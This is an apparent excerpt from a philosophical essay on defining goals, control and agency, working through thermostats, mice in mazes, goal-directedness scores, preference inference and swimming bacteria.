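The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for features that all goal-directed behaviour has in common, rather than for a special mechanism. Babcock and McShea adopt two of these features in *Agency as Internal Control*. Persistence is a system's tendency to return to its course after something knocks it off. Plasticity is its tendency to find that course from many different starting points. The water content of human blood, for example, stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys and other organs adjust whenever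 it strays.

The same equation governs both rooms, so they are equally persistent and plastic. Nagel tried to exclude cases like the second room by also requiring a certain independence among the parts of the system. A pendulum returns to rest from any starting point, but physical law fixes how the force pulling it back depends on its position. The laws of physics alone don't determine how the kidneys must respond to a given amount of water in the blood. Similarly, an electrician could wire a heater to run harder in a hot room, but heat can't flow unaided through a wall from a cold room into a warm one.

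This condition separates the heater from the wall without mentioning anybody's intentions. But whether the heater meets it depends on what we hold fixed. Once the electrician has finished, the heater's output follows from the temperature by physical law, as the pull on the pendulum follows from its position. Persistence and plasticity also identify the wrong goal, because the heated room keeps returning to 18.5 °C, while the thermostat is set to 20 °C.

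Babcock and McShea accept awkward cases such as a rock falling down a well, which they consider minimally goal-directed because the gravitational field directs it to the bottom. They hold that all goal-directed things are directed by a larger field around them. Their main example is a dung beetle, which carries its dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it and uses the polarised light of the sky to stay on course. When researchers fitted some beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. On this theory, the second room is not a counterexample, because the warm flat is a field that directs the room's temperature.

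The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light provides the goal. A beetle that wanted to walk back to the pile could use the same sky to keep a straight course in the opposite direction. The light seems to do for the beetle what the thermometer reading does for the heater, while something in the beetle sets its course. Babcock and McShea concede that whether a thing inside a field will behave in a goal-directed way depends on the mechanisms inside the thing, and can't be predicted from the field alone. They are right that those mechanisms need outside information to work, but a thermostat needs it too.

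Babcock and McShea reserve agency for systems that contain both the directing field and what it directs. A swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children is acting, because what she wants controls her movements, whereas a swimmer whom a current carries out is not. They suggest that her want might be a large-scale pattern of activity in her brain. By the same standard, a hurricane has some agency because its rotating winds direct its eye, and they embrace this conclusion.

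They use a definition of *control* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in which one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. They use it to distinguish control from mere causation. Someone who rolls dice causes them to land as they do, but does not control the numbers. The definition isn't circular, but it is very permissive. If a room warms by 0.9 degrees whenever the neighbour's flat warms by one degree, then by this definition the flat controls the room. Similarly, if the climber's fright reliably loosened his grip, then the fright controlled his hands, but this doesn't explain why the climber himself didn't control them.

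### Back to what somebody wants

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) brings goals back into the definition of control. It notes that people who warn of humanity losing control to AI often fail to define the term. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. One thing may set a goal and use another to achieve it, as a tenant uses a heater.

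Under these conditions, nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to rise, because it would rise anyway, and even a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery by wanting to win, because she couldn't do it reliably. The definition also distinguishes the two rooms, because a tenant with a heater can choose a temperature and get it, while the room by the warm flat will settle at 18.5 °C whatever its tenant wants. If a tenant with a heater wants 20 °C and knows about the shortfall, she can turn the dial to about 21.7 °C, and the room will settle at 20 °C. The definition correctly makes 20 °C the goal, rather than the dial setting, because that is the temperature she wants.

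But this success depends on the word "desired". Chin and colleagues give desire a functional meaning, so that a company can want higher profits without being conscious. They say that anything that can set goals has desires in this sense. Control is therefore defined by goals, goals by desires, and desires by the ability to set goals. This circularity does little harm to their own project of working out how people and institutions might lose control of things they care about, because nobody doubts that people want things such as food. It would be a problem for anyone using the definition to decide whether a thermostat has goals.

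In 2022 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wants to revise the whole network of concepts around agency, tried to define control without mentioning goals. In one definition, an element of a system controls another when it makes the other do something. In others, an element exerts control when it determines how an assembly behaves, modifies another element's state, or selects something according to a criterion. None of these satisfied him, because we understand "makes", "determines", "modifies" and "selects" only roughly. Some definitions also seemed too broad. They would imply that a message controls someone who reads it and revises her beliefs by a rule, which he found a little counterintuitive.

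A causal definition might end this regress. For example, one thing makes another do something if changing the first would change what the second does. Benson-Tilsen agrees that causal definitions could make his four verbs precise, but he thinks they would lose part of the meaning of *control*. If a woman says that her desire for ice cream is controlling where she walks, she may mean that she is choosing her steps by whether they will get her ice cream, and that this street leads to some. He takes this to explain her route, and explanations don't have to be causal.

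His example doesn't settle the matter, because this explanation could well be causal. If she lost her desire for ice cream, or learned that the shop had closed, she would walk somewhere else. A bigger problem is that the causal definition counts too many things as control. Water that freezes in a crack makes a rock split, and an avalanche determines what happens to a village, but neither controls anything. A commenter on the essay gave these examples, and pointed out that an avalanche about to miss the village would not veer towards it. He proposed that control requires a variable, a way of sensing it, a reference value, a range of possible actions, and a rule for choosing actions that bring the variable closer to the reference value.

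Benson-Tilsen accepted this as one notion of control but wanted to know what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. To answer that, we would need to know where the reference value comes from. The commenter suggested that a mind and body consist of many layers of control systems, each setting the reference values for the layer below, down to the muscles. This could explain why a woman's hand turns a dial to a particular number, but the top layer still needs a reference value from somewhere. In the heated flat, the dial is set to that number because the tenant wanted to be warm.

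## The mouse in the maze: reading goals off behaviour

Other people can observe the tenant crossing the room and turning the dial, but not her desire for warmth. In the first half of the twentieth century, many philosophers and psychologists hoped to define mental states by behaviour, so that wanting warmth would just be a tendency to do things that make one warmer. In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each explained why this doesn't work.

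Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in a maze, with cheese on the left. If it wants the cheese, it will turn left if it believes the cheese is there, but right if it believes the cheese is on the right. A mouse that believes the cheese is on the left will turn left if it is hungry, but right if it hates the smell of cheese. We can't say what a mouse with a given desire will do without mentioning its beliefs, or what a mouse with a given belief will do without mentioning its desires, so we can't define either from behaviour alone.

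Researchers who try to infer people's preferences from their choices face the same circularity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use for this, and explains that many combinations of preferences and beliefs fit the same choices. If a woman keeps facing the same two situations, with two possible actions in each, an observer can measure two numbers, which are how often she picks the first action in each situation. But a full explanation of her choices needs nine numbers: the value she puts on each action in each situation (four), how likely she thinks each of those actions is to lead to one situation rather than the other (four more), and how heavily she discounts the future.

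The usual solution is to assume either the beliefs or the desires and infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning the game when they serve. This let them infer what the players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Other economists assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want, though they also have to assume something about the preferences, such as the value of one action in each situation.

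### Defining belief and desire together

The philosopher David Lewis, adapting a method of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to define belief and desire without defining either one first. We start by writing down what we think belief and desire do. For the mouse, two lines are enough:

- A mouse that has missed its meals wants cheese, and a mouse that picks up the scent of cheese from the left believes there is cheese on the left.
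- A mouse that wants cheese and believes there is cheese on the left turns left.

We then replace the two mental terms with letters. Missing meals produces a state X, the scent from the left produces a state Y, and a mouse in both states turns left. This sentence mentions meals, scents and turns, but not wanting or believing. Wanting cheese is being in whichever state has X's causes and effects, and believing that there is cheese on the left is being in whichever state has Y's.

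The circle is harmless because we can work out belief and desire together, like the unknowns in a pair of simultaneous equations. From x + y = 10 alone, we can't work out x or y, but if x − y = 2 as well, then x is 6 and y is 4. Sowa's definitions of *agent* and *purpose* are like the first equation alone, because they connect the two words only to each other. Lewis's method also connects belief and desire to things we can observe.

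The method leaves open which physical systems have states that play these parts. Suppose a toy mouse has two switches. A timer closes the first a day after the toy's last feeding, and a chemical sensor closes the second when the scent of cheese comes from the left. When both are closed, a motor turns the toy left. The toy satisfies both lines of the theory, but its first switch seems to be at most a drive, because it helps to trigger a response without representing anything for the toy to get.

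We could add more lines to the theory, for example that a mouse that wants cheese will learn a new route when someone blocks the old one, and will press a lever if that brings cheese. Each addition excludes some toys, but the method gives no rule for when to stop. A theory detailed enough to describe human desires exactly would exclude mice, and loosening it to include all mice would probably let in some machines.

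### The intentional stance

On Daniel Dennett's approach, we don't need to find X and Y inside the mouse. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing a chess computer usually takes the intentional stance, because the physics and the program are too complicated to predict its moves from. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and goals.

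Dennett does not credit a thing with desires when supposing them gains us nothing, so fewer things count as having goals than it may seem. We could predict the temperature of the room beside the hot flat by supposing that the wall wants the room to be warmer, but we can predict it just as easily from the fact that heat flows from warm places to cold ones. He was willing, though, to credit thermostats with very simple beliefs and desires. His test therefore depends on how well we can predict a thing's behaviour without supposing desires, whereas feedback accounts of goals depend on whether the thing corrects its errors.

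Predictive success also needs an explanation. In a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah asked why a system that the stance has predicted well so far should remain predictable in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr replied that a model meant to work in new circumstances has to mirror the real causes of the behaviour, which requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. On this view, the stance defines what we mean by "agent", but the mechanism explains why treating something as an agent keeps working. This is reasonable, but it means we still need to know how the mouse works inside to predict what it will do in a different maze.

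### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They define a decision as goal-directed, with respect to some assignment of values to outcomes, to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it aims at the more valuable outcomes. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision with n options, it is

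score = the highest value, over all models M, of the average of [ln M(choice, given the situation) − ln(1/n)].

M(choice, given the situation) is the probability a model gives to what the mouse did, and the average is over the mouse's actual choices. The term ln(1/n) is the score from guessing at random. If there are several decisions, we add up the bracketed expressions for each one.

The models are imaginary mice that pursue the supposed goal with varying competence. For each level of success possible in the maze, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random behaviour that produces it. This way, they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it achieves the supposed goal.

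Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which side it is on, and it turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We give the cheese a value of +1 and missing it a value of −1. The model that best predicts this mouse also turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that never misses scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that turns at random scores 0.

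The same calculation works for other mice and other goals. The last column treats turning left as the goal, wherever the cheese is.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting cheese | Score for turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always turns towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always turns away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

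The mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time and is perfectly predictable, but supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict it, so its score for pursuing cheese is rightly zero. In the last row, oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because the models include mice that aim for the least valuable outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a mouse does worse than chance.

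The score measures how much evidence a mouse's choices give that it is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random, not how badly it wants the goal. Doubling the value of the cheese therefore doesn't change the score, and a starving mouse and a slightly hungry one both score 0.69 if neither ever misses. More choices can provide more evidence, and a mouse that makes ten such choices perfectly scores 6.9.

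MacDermott and colleagues also extended the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal, by searching a range of possible goals for the one that gives the highest score. They tested both versions on a simulated agent in a four-by-ten grid, where it had to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. As they made its moves more random, both scores fell. In another experiment, they kept the agent's moves optimal and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Its score for the official goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score with the goal left open stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal the experimenters had given it.

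### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the unqualified definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

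But the measure gives the mouse in the empty maze a score of 0, as MacDermott and colleagues had already proved it does for any outcome the decision can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that they all show no goal-directedness. A stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores 0, because with only one option there is nothing to predict.

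They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think the verdict here depends on how we formalise the case. If all that matters is ending up in the black hole, every behaviour achieves the same result, so the only model left is the random one and the score is again 0. The verdict changes only if we count something else as part of the outcome, such as which side the mouse fell in from, but then we are asking about a different goal.

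The empty maze raises a more serious difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard do not press. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese scores 0 for cheese, the same as a mouse that doesn't care about it, and Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole presents the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues can say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is missing, as they do about cases where the experimenter measured the wrong thing. But someone who thinks that having a goal consists in being predictable can't treat the goal as a hidden fact behind the evidence. They would have to say that the searching mouse wants cheese because, by assuming it does, we could predict its behaviour in other mazes that contain cheese. The measure covers only the situations the mouse actually meets, and MacDermott and colleagues leave changes of situation to future work.

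Rajcic and Søgaard's best objection is about how finely we specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might not run at all if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, then wanting cheese and wanting cheddar predict the same turns and get the same score. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter could put cheddar down one path and brie down the other. If the mouse chose between them at random, its score for cheddar would drop to 0. Each such test rules out some goals, but she can always describe two goals that her tests so far don't distinguish.

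The table above contains an extreme version of this problem. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the goal being tested is reaching the cheese and 0.69 when it is turning left. MacDermott and colleagues admit that, with enough freedom in choosing goals, anything that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of acting that way. They avoid this by leaving the mouse's own movements out of the outcomes they score. That is sensible, but the formula doesn't require it, so an experimenter has to decide on it in advance.

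In the last of these cases, two mice in one maze each smell the cheese and respond to the other's choice. If each choice depends on the other, the diagram of causes contains a loop, which the measure does not allow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that if the mice are competing, one that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

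The loop itself is not a deep problem, because two mice that move at the same instant can't both be reacting to each other's move, and if they take turns, each move depends only on earlier ones. We could then treat one mouse's habits as part of the maze and score the other. The score might change with a different rival, and it might be very hard to calculate. But something can be hard to calculate and still be objective, like the weather a month from now.

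Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. They are right that the score depends on which outcomes we choose, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it against the platform or another train, yet everyone who measures it against the platform gets the same answer. Likewise, everyone who scores the 80 per cent mouse for getting cheese gets 0.19. The analogy is limited because there is no rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for turning left, as there is for converting one speed into the other. The mathematics also gives no reason to think cheese is the better choice.

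### Looking for goals inside

If we can't tell the mouse's goal from its behaviour, we might be able to tell from its brain. Researchers look for goals inside artificial neural networks with probes, small classifiers trained to detect some property from a network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one such attempt by Xu and Rivera, and object that two systems can pursue cheese by completely different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, although nothing in its head represents cheese as such.

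Rajcic and Søgaard tested the idea by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance, so the researchers infer that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment supports much less than that. By their own account, Xu and Rivera's probes read a network's activations, the signals that pass through it as it works, rather than its weights. Looking for a goal in the weights is a little like looking for a man's destination in his brain's wiring rather than in its activity as he travels. It's also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal at all. The failure of one kind of probe doesn't show that there was nothing to find, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede.

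Rajcic and Søgaard also cite evidence that points the other way. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks how far an animal has got towards its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a mouse can represent its progress through a task without representing the goal itself. Even so, this activity bears on where the mouse is heading, which someone watching its turns could only have guessed.

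### Three mice that turn the same way

MacDermott and colleagues assume that a mouse pursues its goal with some competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without such an assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further watching can't help.

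Even then, the observer can't work out what the agent wants. The mouse that always turns towards the cheese could be rational and value making exactly these turns. It could be anti-rational, hating these turns and always doing what it values least. Or it could value nothing and have a planner that produces these turns whatever its values are. Any set of values fits any behaviour, because some planner would always turn those values into that behaviour.

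When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Suppose we have the shortest program that specifies any values and planner that fit the mouse's behaviour. With a few more instructions, we can use it to calculate that behaviour, and then define a mouse that values nothing and has a planner that produces the same behaviour. This explanation is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the simplest one, and the same is true of the other two. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds very little length, since "choose the action with the highest value" is no shorter than "choose the action with the lowest value". So simplicity doesn't distinguish a creature's real desires from their opposites.

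Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these three. They argue that it would have to include every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and thousands of years of thought haven't produced a simple theory of rationality.

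A similar argument can be made about physics, but it doesn't worry physicists, because the real laws may still be the simplest explanation of the universe's history. That history follows from the universe's initial state and the laws of nature, but it also follows from an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. If a program can use the real laws to generate the list, the fake law is only slightly more complicated than they are. In the same way, the shortest program for a man's behaviour might be one that computes what he wants and how he plans to get it. It would be complicated, but so would every other program that produced the same behaviour. The conjecture could therefore be false. But the shortest program for a brain might equally contain nothing that corresponds to a list of desires, and the simplest explanation would then leave them out.

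Lewis's method suggests a different reply, at least to the anti-rational mouse. If part of what makes a state a desire for cheese is that it tends to lead its owner to cheese, then a state that leads the mouse away from whatever it "values" is an aversion mislabelled as a desire. The anti-rational mouse that "hates" turning towards the cheese is the ordinary mouse described with both labels reversed. This seems right, but it assumes that creatures are roughly rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need some such assumption and can't get it from observation. The reply also doesn't help with ordinary cases. A man who pays for a gym and never goes may want to be fit but be weak-willed, or he may only want to think of himself as someone who exercises.

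The later paper *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information. Values and planner together contain more information than the behaviour they produce. The paper adds that anyone who knew both the behaviour and the planner could deduce the values. This can't hold for every planner. If a mouse would make the same turns whatever it valued, we couldn't deduce its values from those turns, even if we knew how it planned.

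According to *Human irrationality* (2021), some kinds of irrationality can make values easier to infer if the observer models them correctly. For example, a perfectly rational mouse always takes the larger of two pieces of cheese, so its choice doesn't show how strongly it prefers that piece. If a mouse makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, an observer can infer the strength of its preference from how often it takes the smaller piece.

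Another remedy, used by economists, is to watch someone in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify what a person values, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. But the proof assumes that the person is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen behaviour in every environment, so adding environments wouldn't help.

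Yet people do judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable.

### The interpreter's goals

On Dennett's view, treating the mouse as wanting cheese is justified because it is useful for predicting what the mouse will do, and whatever is useful is useful to someone for some purpose. When readers of jbkjr's essay discussed whether there are observer-independent facts about which things are agents, Gordon Seidoh Worley said that the answer depends on our purpose in sorting the world into categories. Another commenter, dxu, objected that limits on what people can know don't remove the facts. For example, the sky's light has some average wavelength even if nobody can be certain what it is.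 The objection is fair, and Worley's view is also circular, because it explains which things have purposes by appealing to the purposes of the people doing the sorting.

Suppose a biologist treats the mouse as wanting cheese because she wants to predict where it will go. If her wanting this is just a matter of a colleague finding it useful to treat her as wanting it, then his goals need an interpreter too. The two of them could interpret each other, but then nothing would explain why either has any goals. The same problem arose with the man who wanted health, work and money only for the sake of one another.

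A defender of Dennett can avoid this by saying that no actual interpreter is necessary. The assumption only has to be one that would predict the mouse well if anyone made it, and this can be true of a mouse that nobody is watching. The score of 0.19 is the same whether or not anybody calculates it, but it depends on scoring the mouse for cheese rather than for turning left. The biologist asks about cheese because a mouse must eat or it will die, while it can turn left or right without harm. Her reason is based on what the mouse needs, regardless of what she wants to predict.

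## The swimming bacterium: purpose from self-maintenance

Like a mouse, a bacterium must feed or die, but it has no brain with which to want anything. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the guts of people and other animals, is a rod about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a nearly straight run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, which leaves it facing a roughly random new direction.

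In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope. With no attractant to follow, the cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second, and an average run lasted 0.86 seconds and an average tumble 0.14 seconds. When a cell swam towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine, its runs lasted longer.

This is enough to carry the cell towards the attractant, although it never steers. Suppose that it can move only up or down the gradient, that half its runs go each way, and that upward runs last 1.2 seconds and downward runs 0.9. At 14 micrometres per second, one run in each direction moves the cell a net 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 micrometres up the gradient. The two runs and two tumbles take about 2.4 seconds, so the cell climbs roughly a tenth of a millimetre a minute.

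The cell compares concentrations over time. Chemical groups attached to its receptors record the concentration over the last few seconds, and the cell tumbles less if the present concentration is higher than that record. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in a related bacterium by suddenly mixing more attractant evenly into the liquid. The concentration was now the same in every direction, yet the cells almost stopped tumbling for a while.

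We naturally say that *E. coli* swims in order to feed. Its swimming also stirs the water and uses up energy, but we don't say that it swims in order to do those things. When we say it swims to feed, we treat that one effect as a success. Feeding is a success for a laboratory that grows the cells to make insulin, but it harms a patient whose kidneys they have infected. If it is also a success for the cell, we need to explain why without assuming that the cell already has purposes.

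### The regress of observers

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to do this in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that many definitions of agency "rely on additional undefined terms". For example, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it, and Pattie Maes defines one as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals. Someone who doesn't know whether a bacterium acts or has goals can't use these definitions to tell whether it is an agent.

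They also object to letting an observer decide where an agent begins and ends. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a workplace because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary were set this way, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end, much as the mouse's interpreter needed an interpreter. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued that artefacts get their identity from the people who remember and use them, while living things have an identity of their own. Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

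The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks that observers create all boundaries. But a diamond has a boundary whether or not anyone is looking, because its atoms bond to one another much more strongly than to the air around them, and a diamond doesn't make itself. The argument therefore shows that an agent's boundary can't depend on someone else's interests, but not that the agent must produce it. Self-production matters more in their explanation of norms, the standards by which something can succeed or fail.

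### Three conditions and a definition

Their first condition is individuality. A bacterium's metabolism builds its membrane and enzymes, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for metabolism to continue. A gas in a bottle fails this condition because only the bottle holds it together.

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues consider identifying the source by who supplies the energy, but this test has the same trouble with gliding birds as it had with the buzzard. They also consider statistical measures of influence. These have trouble distinguishing a diver from someone who falls off a cliff, because gravity dominates both descents after the first moment. They settle on a weaker idea, that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

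dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the agent's state changes p, which is part of Q, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles, for example, change his situation from standing to falling. For *E. coli*, p could be the direction its motors turn.

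The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent has norms it can fail to meet. Planets don't satisfy it, because they can't fail to obey the laws of physics. A cell's norms come from its own organisation, since it would fall apart without certain reactions. A patient with a Parkinson's tremor satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, because the tremor doesn't serve any norm of his. A kitten warmed by its mother satisfies the first and third, because warmth helps it survive, but not the second, because the mother is the source of the activity.

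So far, the account uses the words it is supposed to explain. It says that an agent "regulates" its interaction with the environment, and it distinguishes regulation from mere change by saying that regulation happens so as to satisfy a norm. "So as to" already expresses a purpose, and the paper uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. Its short definition of agency also contains both "regulating" and "norms". But a longer version replaces them. A system is an agent, in a particular kind of interaction, if:

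- it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one of the others, and would tend to run down in isolation;
- it needs certain conditions that depend on its environment, which consists of the outside processes that affect it and that it affects; and
- it alters the constraints on the interaction in a way that contributes to maintaining some of its own processes.

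"Regulates" now means "alters in a way that contributes to maintaining", and a norm is a condition the network needs in order to keep going. Neither phrase mentions agents or goals, so the claim that the definition isn't circular is largely right.

The observer is harder to remove from the definition. Barandiaran and his co-authors concede that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as an ordinary part of it. One biologist might treat the direction of the motors as a condition that the cell changes, and another might include it in the cell's state. Observers can also pick out the network in more than one way. If two strains of bacteria live on each other's waste, the first clause seems to make the pair a single system. The paper allows such systems to overlap, so the pair and each cell could all be individuals, but then what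 maintains one might harm another.

### Swimming towards useless sugar

In a 1969 paper, Julius Adler tested whether *E. coli* swims towards chemicals because it benefits from consuming them. He put a thin tube of a chemical into a liquid full of bacteria and later counted the cells inside the tube. Mutants that could no longer metabolise galactose still swam towards it. Cells also swam towards fucose, a similar sugar that they could hardly use. Some chemicals that they metabolised well, such as glycerol, did not attract them. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, through specific receptors.

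Under the longer definition, a cell is an agent in an interaction only if the change in its swimming helps to maintain it. A cell that swims into a tube of fucose spends energy and finds no food, so it seems to have made a mistake by the standard of self-maintenance. But because the change in its swimming didn't help, the cell wasn't acting under this definition, and so it can't have made a mistake. The definition therefore rules out the possibility of failure that distinguished agents from planets. It also makes agency depend on luck, since the same swim would qualify if some edible sugar happened to lie beside the fucose.

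We could repair the definition by asking whether this way of swimming usually helps the cell. Swimming towards molecules that resemble galactose probably helps in the gut, but it doesn't help in a flask of fucose, where a cell may spend its whole life. To explain why the gut sets the norm, we would probably have to say that the cell's ancestors lived there and that selection favoured receptors that led them to food. The norm would then come from the receptor's selected function, the effect it was selected for, and not from the cell's present organisation.

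Adler's cells raise another problem. Barandiaran and colleagues' example of an agent is a bacterium that performs "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis", which means that its metabolism influences how it swims towards or away from chemicals. But Adler's mutants swam towards galactose even though they could not metabolize it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole system, acts on that system as an external constraint. They leave open how to treat useful reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism. On a strict reading of their account, the swimming of Adler's bacteria may not count as action, although it is the best understood in biology.

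In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a model of a simple cell in which metabolism itself controls the tumbling. When its metabolism is going well, the cell tumbles less and keeps its course. It would not swim towards fucose if it couldn't use it, but it could follow a food that none of its ancestors had met. Its behaviour fits the definition much better, because its metabolism controls the swimming and the swimming helps to maintain the metabolism. The cell could still go wrong, for instance by following a poison that briefly speeds up its metabolism before killing it.

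Real *E. coli* combines the two methods. One of its receptors, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's energy-producing reactions and helps guide it towards oxygen. The cell's metabolism therefore has some influence on where it swims, although its sugar receptors can lead it to things it can't eat.

### Why staying alive should be a standard

Even if swimming always led to food, a critic could say that self-maintenance is just another fact about the cell. A puddle lasts longer in the shade, but it hasn't failed at anything if the sun dries it up.

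The reply, from Jonas, is that a cell exists only as long as it keeps doing things. The puddle does nothing to keep itself going, whereas the cell still exists partly because it feeds. This is a good reason to single out survival from the other effects of swimming, such as stirring the water, but it doesn't show that the cell ought to feed. The cell must feed if it is to survive, just as it must starve if it is to die. We treat only the first as a norm because the cell's activities, taken together, tend to keep it alive.

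This gives us a modest sense in which feeding is good for the cell, whatever the laboratory or the patient wants. Barandiaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that events become meaningful to the agent, which they call sense-making. Their account supports this claim if it means only that the cell responds differently to events that affect its survival. But the account gives no reason to think that anything matters to the cell the way pain matters to Hume's man.

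Organisms also do things that shorten their lives. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, describe small marsupials of the genus *Antechinus*, whose males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Among bacteria, some strains of *E. coli* make toxins called colicins, which kill competing strains, but a cell usually releases them by bursting, so the purpose of releasing them this way can't be to maintain that cell.

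One response is to extend the self. In 2011, Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argued that reproductive traits help to maintain an organisation that lasts across generations. This could explain what mating is for in *Antechinus*. A burst cell leaves no descendants, though, so we would have to extend the self again to include its surviving relatives. The self would then reach beyond the cell's membrane, and what counts as maintaining it would be close to what natural selection favours.

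Barandiaran and his co-authors have another response, because they allow norms that don't come from survival. Habits and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves, and the definition requires an agent to maintain only some of its processes. Smoking a cigarette might then count as a success because it keeps the smoker's habit going, even though it damages his lungs. This is a plausible way to think about habits, but it gives the smoker two conflicting internal standards, and the definition doesn't determine which is his.

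### Flames, storms and anticipation

A candle flame keeps itself going too. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process depends on another and stops without it, so the flame seems to satisfy the first clause of the definition. The flame even draws in fresh oxygen by heating the air around it.

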